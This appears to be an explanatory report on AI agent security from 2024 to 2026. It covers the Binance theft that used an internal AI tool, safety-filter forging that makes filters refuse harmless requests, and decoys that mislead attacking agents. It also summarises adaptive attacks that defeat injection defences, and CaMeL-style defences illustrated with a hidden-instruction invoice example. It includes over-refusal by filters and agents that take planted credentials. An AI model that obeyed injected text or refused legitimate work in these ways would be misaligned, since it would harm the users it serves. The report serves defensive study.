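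- In September, a second engineer downloaded malicious code after interviewing for a job at a company that did not exist.
- On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' systems.
- On 29 October, they used one of those developers' computers and the other's credentials to start the theft.

*Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported a warning on 30 October, before Binance had published any of its account, that the theft signalled a wave of AI hacking. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, also said that AI was making hacking much easier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). That may be true in general, but Binance's account does not mention the attackers using an AI model of their own.

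In the Binance hack, the first employee was trying to install an AI coding tool in June when they clicked a malicious advertisement and received a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing software. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were "Vibe Coding"*, cites this installation attempt to blame employees who build software by describing it to an AI, but the same advertisement could have caught someone installing a text editor.

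Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, gave a narrower interpretation in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal said that every step except the one on 20 October used familiar methods and needed no AI model. The new element was that the victim's own AI tool helped the attackers. Segal's company sells a product for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, but this interpretation fits the published timeline better than the others.

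Late in November, Binance's co-chief executive He Yi said the company might have given its internal AI tools too much access when it introduced them, and that this might be connected to the theft. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports the remark and adds that the technical cause had not yet been conclusively established.

How to classify the attack depends on how the attackers used the tool, which is still unsettled. They may have planted text that the tool mistook for an instruction, which would be prompt injection. But they controlled an engineer's computer, so they may instead have used the tool under the engineer's name, with real credentials and within its normal permissions. In that case the tool did not misread any text, and a conventional program with the same access would have worked equally well.

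The tool was clearly part of the attack, because the attackers needed the two developers' systems for the final step. It is much harder to know whether they would have failed without it, because they had spent months on the operation and had already compromised two engineers by other means. The theft is good evidence that a widely connected AI tool can help an intruder move through a company, but very weak evidence about how easily text from strangers deceives agents.

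### A software flaw or a failure of judgement

Many security engineers see prompt injection as a new form of an old software flaw. Websites used to build database commands by inserting whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type something that the database would execute. Programmers learned to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A related idea is the "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists confused-deputy attacks among the main dangers once agents can use tools.

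This view explains why a page's structure cut how often agents followed injected instructions from 8% to about 1%, since structure carries some information about where text belongs. It also fits the forged click in Claude for Chrome, which involved no persuasion, and He Yi's concern about excessive access. If it were the whole explanation, reliably separating instructions from data would end the problem, as it largely did for databases.

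The other view compares agents to gullible people. A person can also accept forged minutes or believe a fake review, and the $3 licence scam showed its payment page to human developers as well as agents. Binance's engineers fell for an advertisement and a fake recruiter. After the theft, the company tested its staff with simulated phishing, and seven failed, according to InternetUA. Gullibility also explains why a neutral tone misled Zhan and colleagues' agents more than a rumour did, and why the genuine DeBank site protected every model in Zscaler's test.

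The kettle purchase helps separate the two. An agent that always knew who wrote each sentence and took orders only from its user would ignore the shop's instruction to add a $15 fee. It would know that the shop itself had claimed to be the official outlet, but it would still have to decide whether to believe the claim, perhaps by asking the manufacturer. It would also know that 88 strangers had praised the dishonest seller's kettle, but not whether any of them had bought one.

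Separating instructions from data cannot stop a false review from misleading an agent, because the user wants reviews to affect the agent's choice. Zhan and colleagues define an attack as a change to the agent's surroundings that alters its response to the same request. An honest new review can do the same. The false review differs only in being false, and the agent needs evidence from outside the review to find that out.

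Agents also make errors that people rarely would. A model grading mathematics may accept a colon as the solution to a problem, which few human examiners would do, and a shopping agent may obey text that the browser does not display to a human shopper. Some of the agents' errors come from how software feeds them text and from patterns they learned in training, so teaching them an experienced buyer's scepticism would not necessarily remove those errors.

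A single forgery can also deceive many agents. Many copies of the same model can read the same page on the same day, and a forgery that works reliably on one will probably work on the others until the developer changes the model or the software around it. A confidence trickster, by contrast, has to persuade each shop assistant separately, and an assistant who has heard about the trick may warn the others.

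## False alarms and decoys aimed at AI agents, 2024 to 2026

Instead of making an AI agent obey, an attacker may only need to make it refuse a legitimate request, give up on a task or use up its budget on a worthless lead. Some AI agents now break into computer systems, and defenders can use the same methods against them, because every hour such an agent wastes helps its target.

### Refusals set off by forged danger signs

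Many AI services screen requests with a safety filter, often a second language model that labels each request safe or unsafe. The filter is meant to catch dangerous requests, but it detects wording that resembles them. Most research on these filters concerns suppression, in which a user disguises a harmful request. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) studied forging, in which an attacker makes the filter reject harmless requests, much as a planted virus pattern made antivirus scanners delete harmless files.

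Chat programs often wrap the user's words in a stored template before sending them to the server. The attacker alters this template, for example by exploiting a flaw in the user's software or tricking the user into downloading a doctored version. The attacker uses an automated search to find a short text to insert, one that makes the filter label almost any request unsafe without openly describing anything dangerous. About 30 characters were enough to block over 97% of requests with Llama Guard 3, a filter published by Meta. The search used the filter's internal parameters, which are public for Llama Guard, but many companies keep those of their own filters secret.

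The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) ChatGPT models on 20 examples, after which the models refused 78% of requests. This attack changes how the model responds instead of forging a signature, and it requires access to the training process.

An attacker who can edit a template could break the program, but people are less likely to notice a service that keeps refusing requests than one that crashes. A filter that also screened the web pages an agent reads might be easier to exploit, because anyone can publish a page.

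Raising the filter's threshold is a poor remedy. Suppose the danger scores of harmless and harmful requests follow bell curves centred on 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the filter rejects anything above 2. It classifies 98% of each kind correctly. If planted text adds 4 to a user's scores, the filter rejects 98% of that user's harmless requests. A threshold of 6 would let 98% of them through again, but the filter would then stop only 2% of harmful requests unaffected by planted text.

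Excessive caution can also disable an agent without any attack. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that some defences restricting an agent's actions refuse so early that the agent becomes unusable for complex tasks.

### False weaknesses for attacking agents

A defender can mislead an AI agent that hunts for weaknesses in a computer system by planting a false one, much as a flare misleads a heat-seeking missile. The agent's target class is real vulnerabilities, and its signature is anything that suggests one, such as an exposed password file or careless code. Defenders have long used honeypots, imitation systems with no legitimate purpose, on the assumption that anyone who touches one is probably an intruder.

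According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), two groups adapted honeypots to AI attackers in late 2024. Reworr and Volkov used prompt injections to make attacking agents reveal themselves to a honeypot on the internet, which could then record them. Mantis, a system by Pasquini and colleagues, lures an agent to a decoy service and injects text that disrupts the agent's work or turns it against the attacker's computer.

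*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025), by Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, exploited other weaknesses, such as agents' limited memory, mostly without injected instructions. Its defences protected all 11 practice systems in its tests. However, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis point out in *Rouxii* (2026) that the attacking agents in such tests had no explicit way to recognise deception.

Fixed decoys seem to have less lasting effect on recent models. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 fixed decoys and injections on six models and found that these attacks influenced, on average, fewer than a fifth of an agent's steps.

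### AgentLSD: the same puzzle with and without a decoy

In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of a decoy by giving agents "capture the flag" challenges. The solver breaks into a purpose-built website to find a secret string called the flag, so the agents did an intruder's work without causing harm. The adversary could control some of the text the agents read, including its wording and position, but couldn't alter the model, its instructions or its tools. The decoys were fixed in advance and the same for every agent, and nobody warned the agents about them.

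The researchers' software inserted one decoy at a time into the pages the website returned, leaving the vulnerability, the solution and the flag-checking unchanged. Six models first attempted 11 challenges without decoys and captured 136 flags in 330 attempts (41%). The researchers then dropped four challenges that the models rarely or never solved, because they could not have attributed failure on those to the decoys, and reported results for the five solved most often. Three models faced all 14 decoys, while GPT-5, which was more expensive to run, faced only the five most damaging.

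The most effective decoys redirected the search with official-looking notes pointing to a fake administrator page or mentions of a tempting file or address. With these decoys, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B typically lost half to two-thirds of the flags it had captured without them. False confirmations, such as a wrong description of what a flag looks like, did moderate damage. Decoys that only invited pointless work hardly changed the success rate. GPT-5 also lost some flags.

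In the table, the first column comes from 25 attempts per model, and the second is calculated from the last three.

| Model | Solved, no decoys | Solved, with decoys | Visited a decoy | Solved after a visit | Solved without a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 88% | 83% | 39% | 70% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 96% | 86% | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 76% | 48% | 47% | 28% | 65% |

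Golinelli and colleagues conclude that avoiding decoys matters less than leaving them quickly. GPT-OSS spent a median of about 14 steps on decoy pages, compared with about four for the other two models. Their explanation is plausible, but an agent that is already stuck may be more likely to try a decoy, so the visit may not have caused the failure. DeepSeek did equally well whether or not it visited a decoy, but both success rates were below the 96% it achieved without decoys. One likely reason is that some decoys mislead an agent that only reads them. For example, a false flag format cut DeepSeek's success on one challenge from four of five attempts to two.

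The decoys increased agents' effort more consistently than they reduced the number of flags found. Agents that still found the flag typically needed 20 more turns (calls to the model) and 2,000 more reasoning tokens (pieces of text the model produces while working through a problem). On one easy challenge, a false error page raised the number of turns Gemma needed from about 10 to 49, although Gemma still succeeded every time. At that rate, an attacker limited to 490 turns could solve about 49 such challenges without the decoy but only ten with it.

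These figures exclude failed attempts, which usually take much longer. The study also had no control using harmless text of similar length, so longer pages may account for some of the extra work. With five attempts for each combination and no significance tests, the broad patterns are more reliable than the results for single decoys.

### What a warning changes

Golinelli and colleagues note that agents might do better if told how to identify and escape decoys. Two other studies tested warnings, with very different results.

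Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, planted false vulnerabilities in the source code of 33 open-source projects. Their system, RedHerring, works because an agent needs much less effort to suspect a vulnerability than to confirm one. In 300 trial runs, checking a suspicion took 11 times as long as forming it. Each decoy imitates a real past vulnerability, but its dangerous code can never run because no input can meet the condition that triggers it.

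One such condition is that a number's square must leave a given remainder when divided by N. Take N = 77 and a remainder of 6. Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can show that no such number exists. A square that leaves 6 when divided by 77 would also leave 6 when divided by 7, but squares divided by 7 leave only 0, 1, 2 or 4. The defender makes N by multiplying two very large primes and keeps the primes secret. The defender can then check the decoy easily, but cryptographers believe the check is infeasible for an attacker who knows N but not the primes.

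With five decoys in each copy of the code, five models found 39% to 60% fewer real vulnerabilities than in code without decoys, within the same limits of three hours and 300 rounds. The researchers then warned the worst-affected model, Qwen3.8-Flash, that the code might contain decoys. When warned, it found 37% fewer vulnerabilities in code with decoys than in clean code, compared with 60% fewer when unwarned. But the warning also made it find fewer vulnerabilities in clean code, so the warning and decoys together reduced its findings by more than 37%.

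Harmless extra code caused the smallest loss, even though the agent used more tokens on it than on some weaker decoys. This is good evidence that the loss comes from code that falsely appears vulnerable, rather than from the extra reading. The decoys may delay discovery more than they prevent it, because an attacker with a larger budget could keep searching.

Cordeiro and colleagues gave agents more specific help by adding an explanation of what known signs of a honeypot mean to the prompt. Without the explanation, three open models scanning networks that contained widely used honeypots identified 19% of 1,008 imitation services. With it, they identified 97%, and they mistook a real service for a honeypot once in 142 cases, compared with seven times without it. The signs appeared about equally often in both conditions, so the agents without the explanation usually had the information to tell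 honeypots from real services but did not use it.

Specific help worked so well because these honeypots had published defects, just as the two-colour missile worked because flares were always much hotter than an engine. RedHerring's designers tried to leave no easy way to tell decoys from real targets, so a general warning could only make the agent more selective. Informed agents will probably recognise an unmodified, well-known honeypot, but the 97% figure doesn't apply to decoys whose defects nobody has published.

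### Newer models and adaptive decoys

Some decoys now adapt to what the agent does. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) tested eight publicly available attacking agents, each with two models and three attempts per model, on a website with one real vulnerability and a separate decoy page. The agents exploited the real vulnerability in 46 of 48 attempts without a decoy, 44 with a fixed decoy and 38 with an adaptive one. Two agents running on DeepSeek models accounted for six of the eight fewer successes with the adaptive decoy than with no decoy.

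This decoy was also designed to obtain the attacker's own access key, and did so nine times, all from the same two agents. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 5 recognised the request as an attempt to steal credentials and still succeeded in 16 of 18 attempts, down from 17. However, a suspicious request for a key may be easier to recognise than a false vulnerability, and three attempts per combination are too few to rank the models.

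AgentSnare's decoys had a much larger effect than AgentTrap's. The system builds new files and services as the agent explores, and agents spent half of their actions on them. Four models attacked 15 web applications, with three attempts at each, and never exploited a real one. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since agents almost always exploited the vulnerability in AgentTrap's website when nothing distracted them.

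A decoy can also help defenders without misleading an agent for long, because touching it can reveal the agent. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) built a router that detects visitors who open a planted page, use a planted password or attack a part of the site that the defender expects intruders to try, then sends all their later requests to an isolated copy of the site. They tested it against Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions.

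| Attacker and tasks | Real sites compromised, no defence | Real sites compromised, with decoys and router |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX's attacks still worked on the isolated copy in 26 of the 60 tasks, so the router protected the real sites by diverting successful attacks to the copy. A decoy exposed ARTEX in 23 of the 51 valid runs, and an attack on an expected weak point exposed it in the other 28. The researchers did not compare their system with one that blocks the same visitors, so it is unclear how much the decoys add. The system would also treat an attacker who changed identity as a new visitor.

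ARTEX, which used a DeepSeek model, reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs across two versions of the defence. In five of those 30 runs, it identified another item as a decoy in the same report. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. Both had instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts. This suggests some models resist false evidence better, but the software and instructions also differed, so the model may not fully explain the result.

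### When the defender's own agent takes the bait

Honeypots are useful as alarms only if legitimate users leave them alone. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, gave a legitimate AI agent the correct key to a set of records. While exploring, the agent found a planted key that looked leaked, used it instead of its own, and lost its access. In another trial, a legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone. These were single trials with small models, so they show that the error can happen but not how often.

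An attacker could in principle cause such a false trigger deliberately by planting text that sends a company's own agent to the bait. The alarm would then shut out a legitimate agent, much as forged traffic could make a network filter block an essential server. Attackers can also target defending agents directly by planting false evidence. Golinelli and colleagues give the example of a forged log entry that marks a problem as already fixed, which might end an investigation even though the entry contains no instructions for the agent.

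An agent that a project's own developers use to find bugs could also waste time on RedHerring's decoys, unless the developers give it a list of where they are. Anyone else who obtained that list could skip the decoys too.

These risks are harder to justify where a simple repair is available. In a controlled test by Ghifiardi, an attacking agent stole records in all 20 sessions when the system leaked a real key. It stole none in 20 sessions after he closed the leak, and none in 20 more when he also put a decoy key in its place. The decoy key did identify the attacker in 19 of those last 20 sessions. In an earlier trial, where the real leak remained open, the agent ignored every decoy beside it.

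The harm from a false alarm depends partly on how the system responds. Ghifiardi's system suspended a client for 15 minutes. Roh and colleagues' router never returns a visitor to the real site, so a customer mistaken for an attacker would stay on the copy. The router made no such mistake in 117 trials with a harmless program that followed links, but the program did not log in, search or upload files as real customers do.

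## Designs that make agents harder to deceive, 2024 to 2026

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its inbox and bank account and tells it to pay suppliers' invoices. A thief could send the agent an invoice with an instruction in invisible text to transfer another $4,000 to the thief. Or the thief could send a false invoice that contains no instructions and looks like the usual bill from a paper merchant the company has used for years, but with the thief's bank details.

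Developers can separate commands from data, check where information came from, limit what a deceived agent can do, or train the model to recognise forged instructions. Some of these defences work well against hidden instructions but barely work against false invoices.

### Recognising forged instructions

The most direct defence is to help the model distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's. Developers can mark trusted text with special symbols, repeat the user's request after the outside text, or train the model to rank instructions by their source. They can also add a detector, a separate model that flags suspicious text. All these methods still depend on how a model reads the text.

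Many published defences of this kind seemed to work because researchers had tested them on fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 such defences. In their main automated attack on agents, a language model proposed wordings, software scored how well each one worked against the defended system, and the model then varied the best ones. More than 500 people also tried to defeat the defences in an online contest.

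| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Compares the agent's actions with and without the user's request | 95% |

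Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. MELON, another defence, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise, and if the agent takes the same actions again, MELON attributes them to the outside text. The automated search defeated MELON 76% of the time without details of how it works. Given full details, the search found wordings that took effect only in the real run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

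Some successful attacks presented the harmful action as a routine step in the user's task. For example, an invoice could mention a company policy requiring a registration payment before any bill is settled. A detector strict enough to flag such text would also flag many honest business messages.

These percentages don't measure the chance that a single email from a thief would work, because the attackers had large computing budgets and, against the detectors, could see how suspicious each wording had seemed. A thief usually gets much less feedback. But people in the contest also had limited information, and together they succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, compared with 69% for the automated search. The study is strong evidence that the original tests were misleading. In 2026, Baek and colleagues still listed limited testing against adaptive attackers among the field's weaknesses.

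### Injection rates for current models

Developers now train their models against attackers that keep improving. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI used self-play to train an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and it uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its main models. This resembles the adversarial training that held up longer than other defences in image recognition.

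OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that injections hidden in outside material succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. GPT-Red also supplied the attacks for this test, so the result may overstate how well Astra resists unfamiliar attackers. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

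On a nearly identical Gray Swan test, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate against Claude Fable 5.1 of 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15. The attacks in this test were fixed, but Gray Swan also trained an adaptive attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic switched on its probes, which inspect material from tools before the model acts on it, the attacker still succeeded in 13% of attempts, and at least once in 36 scenarios.

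Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong, because it had practised on the same scenarios. A safety filter that looks for hacking requests sent about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so Fable 5.1 may be far more resistant than the 57% figure suggests. But the filter did not choose requests at random, and the ones it left to Fable 5.1 may have contained attacks that were easier to resist. Users also face the combined system, in which the filter seems to have made these attacks more likely to succeed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor on 9 November, so these figures do not describe the latest model.

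Even a low rate matters if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 10%. In practice, attempts are not independent, as in the public contest of 2025. In February 2026 VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen without safeguards. A single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached 98% by the 20th. Attacks apparently almost always fail on some tasks and quickly succeed on others, so a calculation that assumes independence can overstate the danger to any one task.

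Better recognition therefore makes the hidden instruction less likely to work, but doesn't guarantee that it will fail. It does little against the false invoice, which contains no forged instruction to recognise. A model might notice the changed account number, but only if it could compare the invoice with earlier ones.

### How CaMeL separates commands from data

Other designers assume that forged text will sometimes fool a model, and build the system so that a fooled model cannot act. In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed using two models, one that plans and uses tools, and another that reads outside material but has no tools. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues developed this idea into CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in their 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

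*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, describes its parts. With the invoice agent, they would work as follows:

1. The user asks the agent to pay this month's invoice from the paper merchant. A planning model sees this request but not the invoice. It writes a short program to find the invoice, read the amount and account number, and make one payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. Only the interpreter can use the tools.
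3. When the program needs the amount and account number, the interpreter gives the invoice to a quarantined model. This model can read the text and return values, but it cannot use tools or send instructions to the planning model.
4. The interpreter stores each value with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks a policy, a rule that a developer has written in code. The policy examines the payment and the tags, then allows or blocks it.

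A hidden instruction to transfer another $4,000 fails because the program contains only one payment, and the quarantined model cannot add a second even if it is completely fooled. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for a formal model of agents. Changing data that the system labels as untrusted cannot change any value that it treats as trusted. The proof covers every possible wording, while tests of a detector can cover only the wordings tried.

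The hidden text could still make the quarantined model return the thief's account number instead of the merchant's, and the agent would then make the planned payment to the wrong account. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that separating the models protects the sequence of actions but does not necessarily protect the data used in them. CaMeL's policies can address this, for example by blocking any payment to an account number that came from an email.

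A false invoice can send a payment to a thief even when the separation of data from commands works as intended. The quarantined model correctly extracts the account number printed on the invoice, and the interpreter sends the one payment the user requested to that account.

A policy against using emailed account numbers would stop this theft too, but the company would need another source for the numbers. If the company instead allowed emailed numbers so that the agent could pay new suppliers without help, CaMeL would make the fraudulent payment.

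### What the separation costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) says this loss is modest and should shrink as models get better at writing plans.

Splitting an agent into a planner and a reader limits some tasks much more than others. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a simplified version of this split with a small Llama model. None of 210 attacks succeeded, and the system still adequately summarised nine out of ten harmless web pages. Summarising is an easy case because the agent can plan it without knowing what the page contains. Under a strict split, an agent cannot carry out a request to do whatever the manager's latest email asks, because the necessary actions appear only in the untrusted email.

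Paying invoices falls between these cases. The agent can plan an ordinary payment in advance, but an invoice might include a discount for early payment or make half the amount due on delivery. The planner would have to allow for these terms before seeing the invoice, or the agent would have to pass unusual invoices to a person.

Nasr and colleagues did not include CaMeL among the 12 defences they attacked, and five of CaMeL's ten authors also worked on that study. CaMeL's main guarantee follows from its design, so the case for it depends less on test results than the case for a detector does. But a programming error or a careless policy could still let an attack through, so adversarial tests by outside researchers would be valuable.

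### Six ways to restrict an agent

CaMeL is the most elaborate of several designs with the same purpose. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

The table applies the patterns to the invoice agent.

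| Pattern | How the agent would work | What a malicious invoice could still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of commands and never sees the results | Nothing the model does |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any invoices | Amounts and recipients |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The treatment of that file |
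| Dual model | A model without tools reads invoices, and the planner handles the results without seeing them | The values returned |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | The values, unless a policy blocks them |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request once the model has turned it into a query | Depends on the other patterns in use |

Unlike the other designs, context minimisation is meant to protect against malicious text in the request itself, which a user might have written deliberately or unknowingly copied from a website.

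Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that collects a month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. An unprotected agent might follow a hidden instruction in a file to send private documents to a stranger. With map-reduce, a malicious file can at worst be accepted as an invoice, which they point out an attacker could also achieve by supplying an actual invoice. This is a large improvement, but it still leaves the company open to fraud through false invoices.

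A fixed plan is also only as safe as the tools in it. An agent limited to finding and moving files could still move confidential ones to a public drive. Stricter patterns take away useful abilities. For example, an agent that never sees the results of a database search cannot judge whether they answer the user's question.

### Checking where information came from

To detect the false invoice, the agent needs evidence about the merchant's account number that the thief did not supply. Some systems help by recording where data came from. *CARI* (2026) lists two, FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity, that attach security labels to data as it moves through an agent and enforce rules based on those labels. CaMeL uses tags for a similar purpose.

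Such a label can show that an account number came from an email rather than the company's supplier register. It could also stay attached to the information when the agent saves it in its notes. But it does not show who really sent the email or whether the number is right.

A digital signature gives better evidence of who sent an invoice. The merchant's software signs each invoice with a secret key, and the agent checks the signature with a matching public key. If a thief changes one digit of the account number, the check fails. Like the coded replies of identification friend or foe, a signature depends on a secret, so a thief can't forge one by copying the merchant's logo and writing style.

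But the company must first obtain the merchant's real public key, and a thief who has broken into the merchant's computer may be able to sign invoices with the secret key. Signatures are also less useful while many honest suppliers don't use them, because the agent cannot treat every unsigned invoice as fraudulent.

A matching name is weak evidence that an invoice is genuine. Between 2013 and 2015, Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian fraudster, obtained more than $100 million from Google and Facebook with false invoices in the name of one of their hardware suppliers. He had registered a company with the supplier's name in Latvia and opened bank accounts for it. Checking that the name on the invoice matched the name on the account would probably not have exposed the fraud. The invoices deceived people who were following their companies' payment procedures, so this weakness is not peculiar to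 AI.

The best defence against changed bank details is to confirm them independently, by calling the merchant before the first payment to a new account on a telephone number the company already had, not the one on the invoice. This works even if the thief controls the merchant's email. It is consistent with Zscaler's finding that every model was protected from the copied DeBank site when it had the genuine one for comparison.

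Confirmation can take little time if the company calls suppliers only about changes to their bank details. Suppose the company has 1,000 suppliers that each send one invoice a month, and 5% of them change banks each year. At ten minutes a call, checking the 50 changes would take about eight hours a year. Checking all 12,000 invoices would take 2,000 hours.

The supplier register then becomes the obvious target. A thief might first ask the company to update the merchant's phone number, then send the false invoice a month later, so the company has to confirm changes to phone numbers as carefully as changes to bank accounts. Confirmation also does not detect a real merchant that charges for paper it never delivered. To detect that, the agent has to compare the invoice with the company's order and a delivery record.

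### Limiting the damage

A company can also limit its losses without knowing whether an invoice is genuine, most simply by giving the agent few permissions. An agent that pays invoices doesn't need to read payroll files or edit the supplier register. *CARI* mentions Progent, a system that lets developers program which tools an agent may use.

A list of permitted destinations is especially effective because the software that enforces it does not interpret text. *The Framing Gap* notes that such a list blocks attacks regardless of their wording, but also blocks legitimate traffic to unlisted destinations. If the bank allows payments only to accounts in the register, the hidden instruction and the false invoice both fail, as long as the register is correct and the agent cannot change it.

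A spending cap limits the loss even when the agent accepts a forgery. If a thief sends N forged invoices, each for the full cap C and with a probability p of being paid, the expected loss is N × p × C. With 1,000 forged invoices and a 2% success rate, the agent pays 20 on average.

| Defence | Forged invoices paid | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 cap | 20 | $100,000 |
| $500 cap | 20 | $10,000 |
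| $500 cap, and confirmation that catches nine in ten | 2 | $1,000 |

Lowering the cap from $5,000 to $500 reduces the loss as much as cutting the success rate from 2% to 0.2% would, and it may be much easier. But a cap on single payments does not stop a thief from sending more invoices, so the company also needs a limit on the total the agent can pay in a day or to a new account. Neither limit would have stopped the $3 licence scam.

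A delay helps the company catch a mistake only if something is likely to reveal it in that time. The real merchant might not ask about a missing payment for weeks, so a three-day delay is more useful if the software also notifies the merchant, at an address already on file, that its bank details have changed. The type of payment also matters, because a bank can sometimes recall a recent transfer, whereas a completed cryptocurrency payment usually cannot be reversed without the recipient's cooperation.

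### Human approval

Lower caps mean more work for people. Suppose 2% of the company's 1,000 monthly invoices exceed $5,000 and 30% exceed $500. If a person must approve every invoice above the cap, lowering it from $5,000 to $500 raises the number of approvals from 20 a month to 300, or about 14 each working day. If one of those 300 invoices is forged, a reviewer who approves them all without looking is right 299 times.

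Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, a problem called approval fatigue. Even an attentive reviewer can miss an attack, such as an email that contains stolen data in invisible characters.

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, list several ways human approval can fail. A button might be marked "Update customer record" when it directly alters a company's main database. Some systems approve a request automatically if nobody answers in time, so an attacker could submit one on Friday evening with a two-hour limit and have it carried out before anyone returns on Monday. Nguyen and colleagues recommend rejecting unanswered requests instead. They compiled their list with help from generative AI and an expert reviewer, and it does not measure how often these failures occur.

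For the invoice agent, the approval screen should show the old and new account numbers side by side, along with how the company confirmed the change. A screen that shows only the merchant's name and the amount would look the same for the real invoice and the false one.

Developers also train agents to decide when to ask for approval. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The table shows how often the agent made an unauthorised transaction with and without a written policy on when to ask.

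| Model | Without policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy helped the older model much more. It barely changed how often Astra leaked private data, which was in 4.3% of tests without the policy and 4.5% with it. These tests were deliberately difficult and mainly measured the agents' own mistakes, so they do not show what a thief could achieve. However, the results suggest that a limit is weak when the agent has to apply it to itself. If the bank's software enforces a $500 cap, the agent cannot exceed it by misunderstanding the rule.

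### What products use in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI combine better recognition of attacks with automatic checks on actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now runs in "auto mode" by default. In this mode, probes scan what the agent reads for injected instructions, and a separate classifier blocks tool use that looks dangerous.

Anthropic tested auto mode on agents using a web browser, with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode. This is encouraging, but Anthropic had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to auto mode. The defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated had also done well against attacks not designed for them. VentureBeat reported that safeguards also cut the success rate of attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus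 4.8, in a browser from 31.5% to 0.5%.

Anthropic argues that an attacker has to defeat the probes and the classifier independently. If each missed 10% of attacks, only 1% would get past both if their errors were unrelated, but up to 10% would if the same wording fooled both. Their errors may well differ because the classifier examines actions while the probes examine incoming text, but measuring by how much would require testing attacks designed to defeat both.

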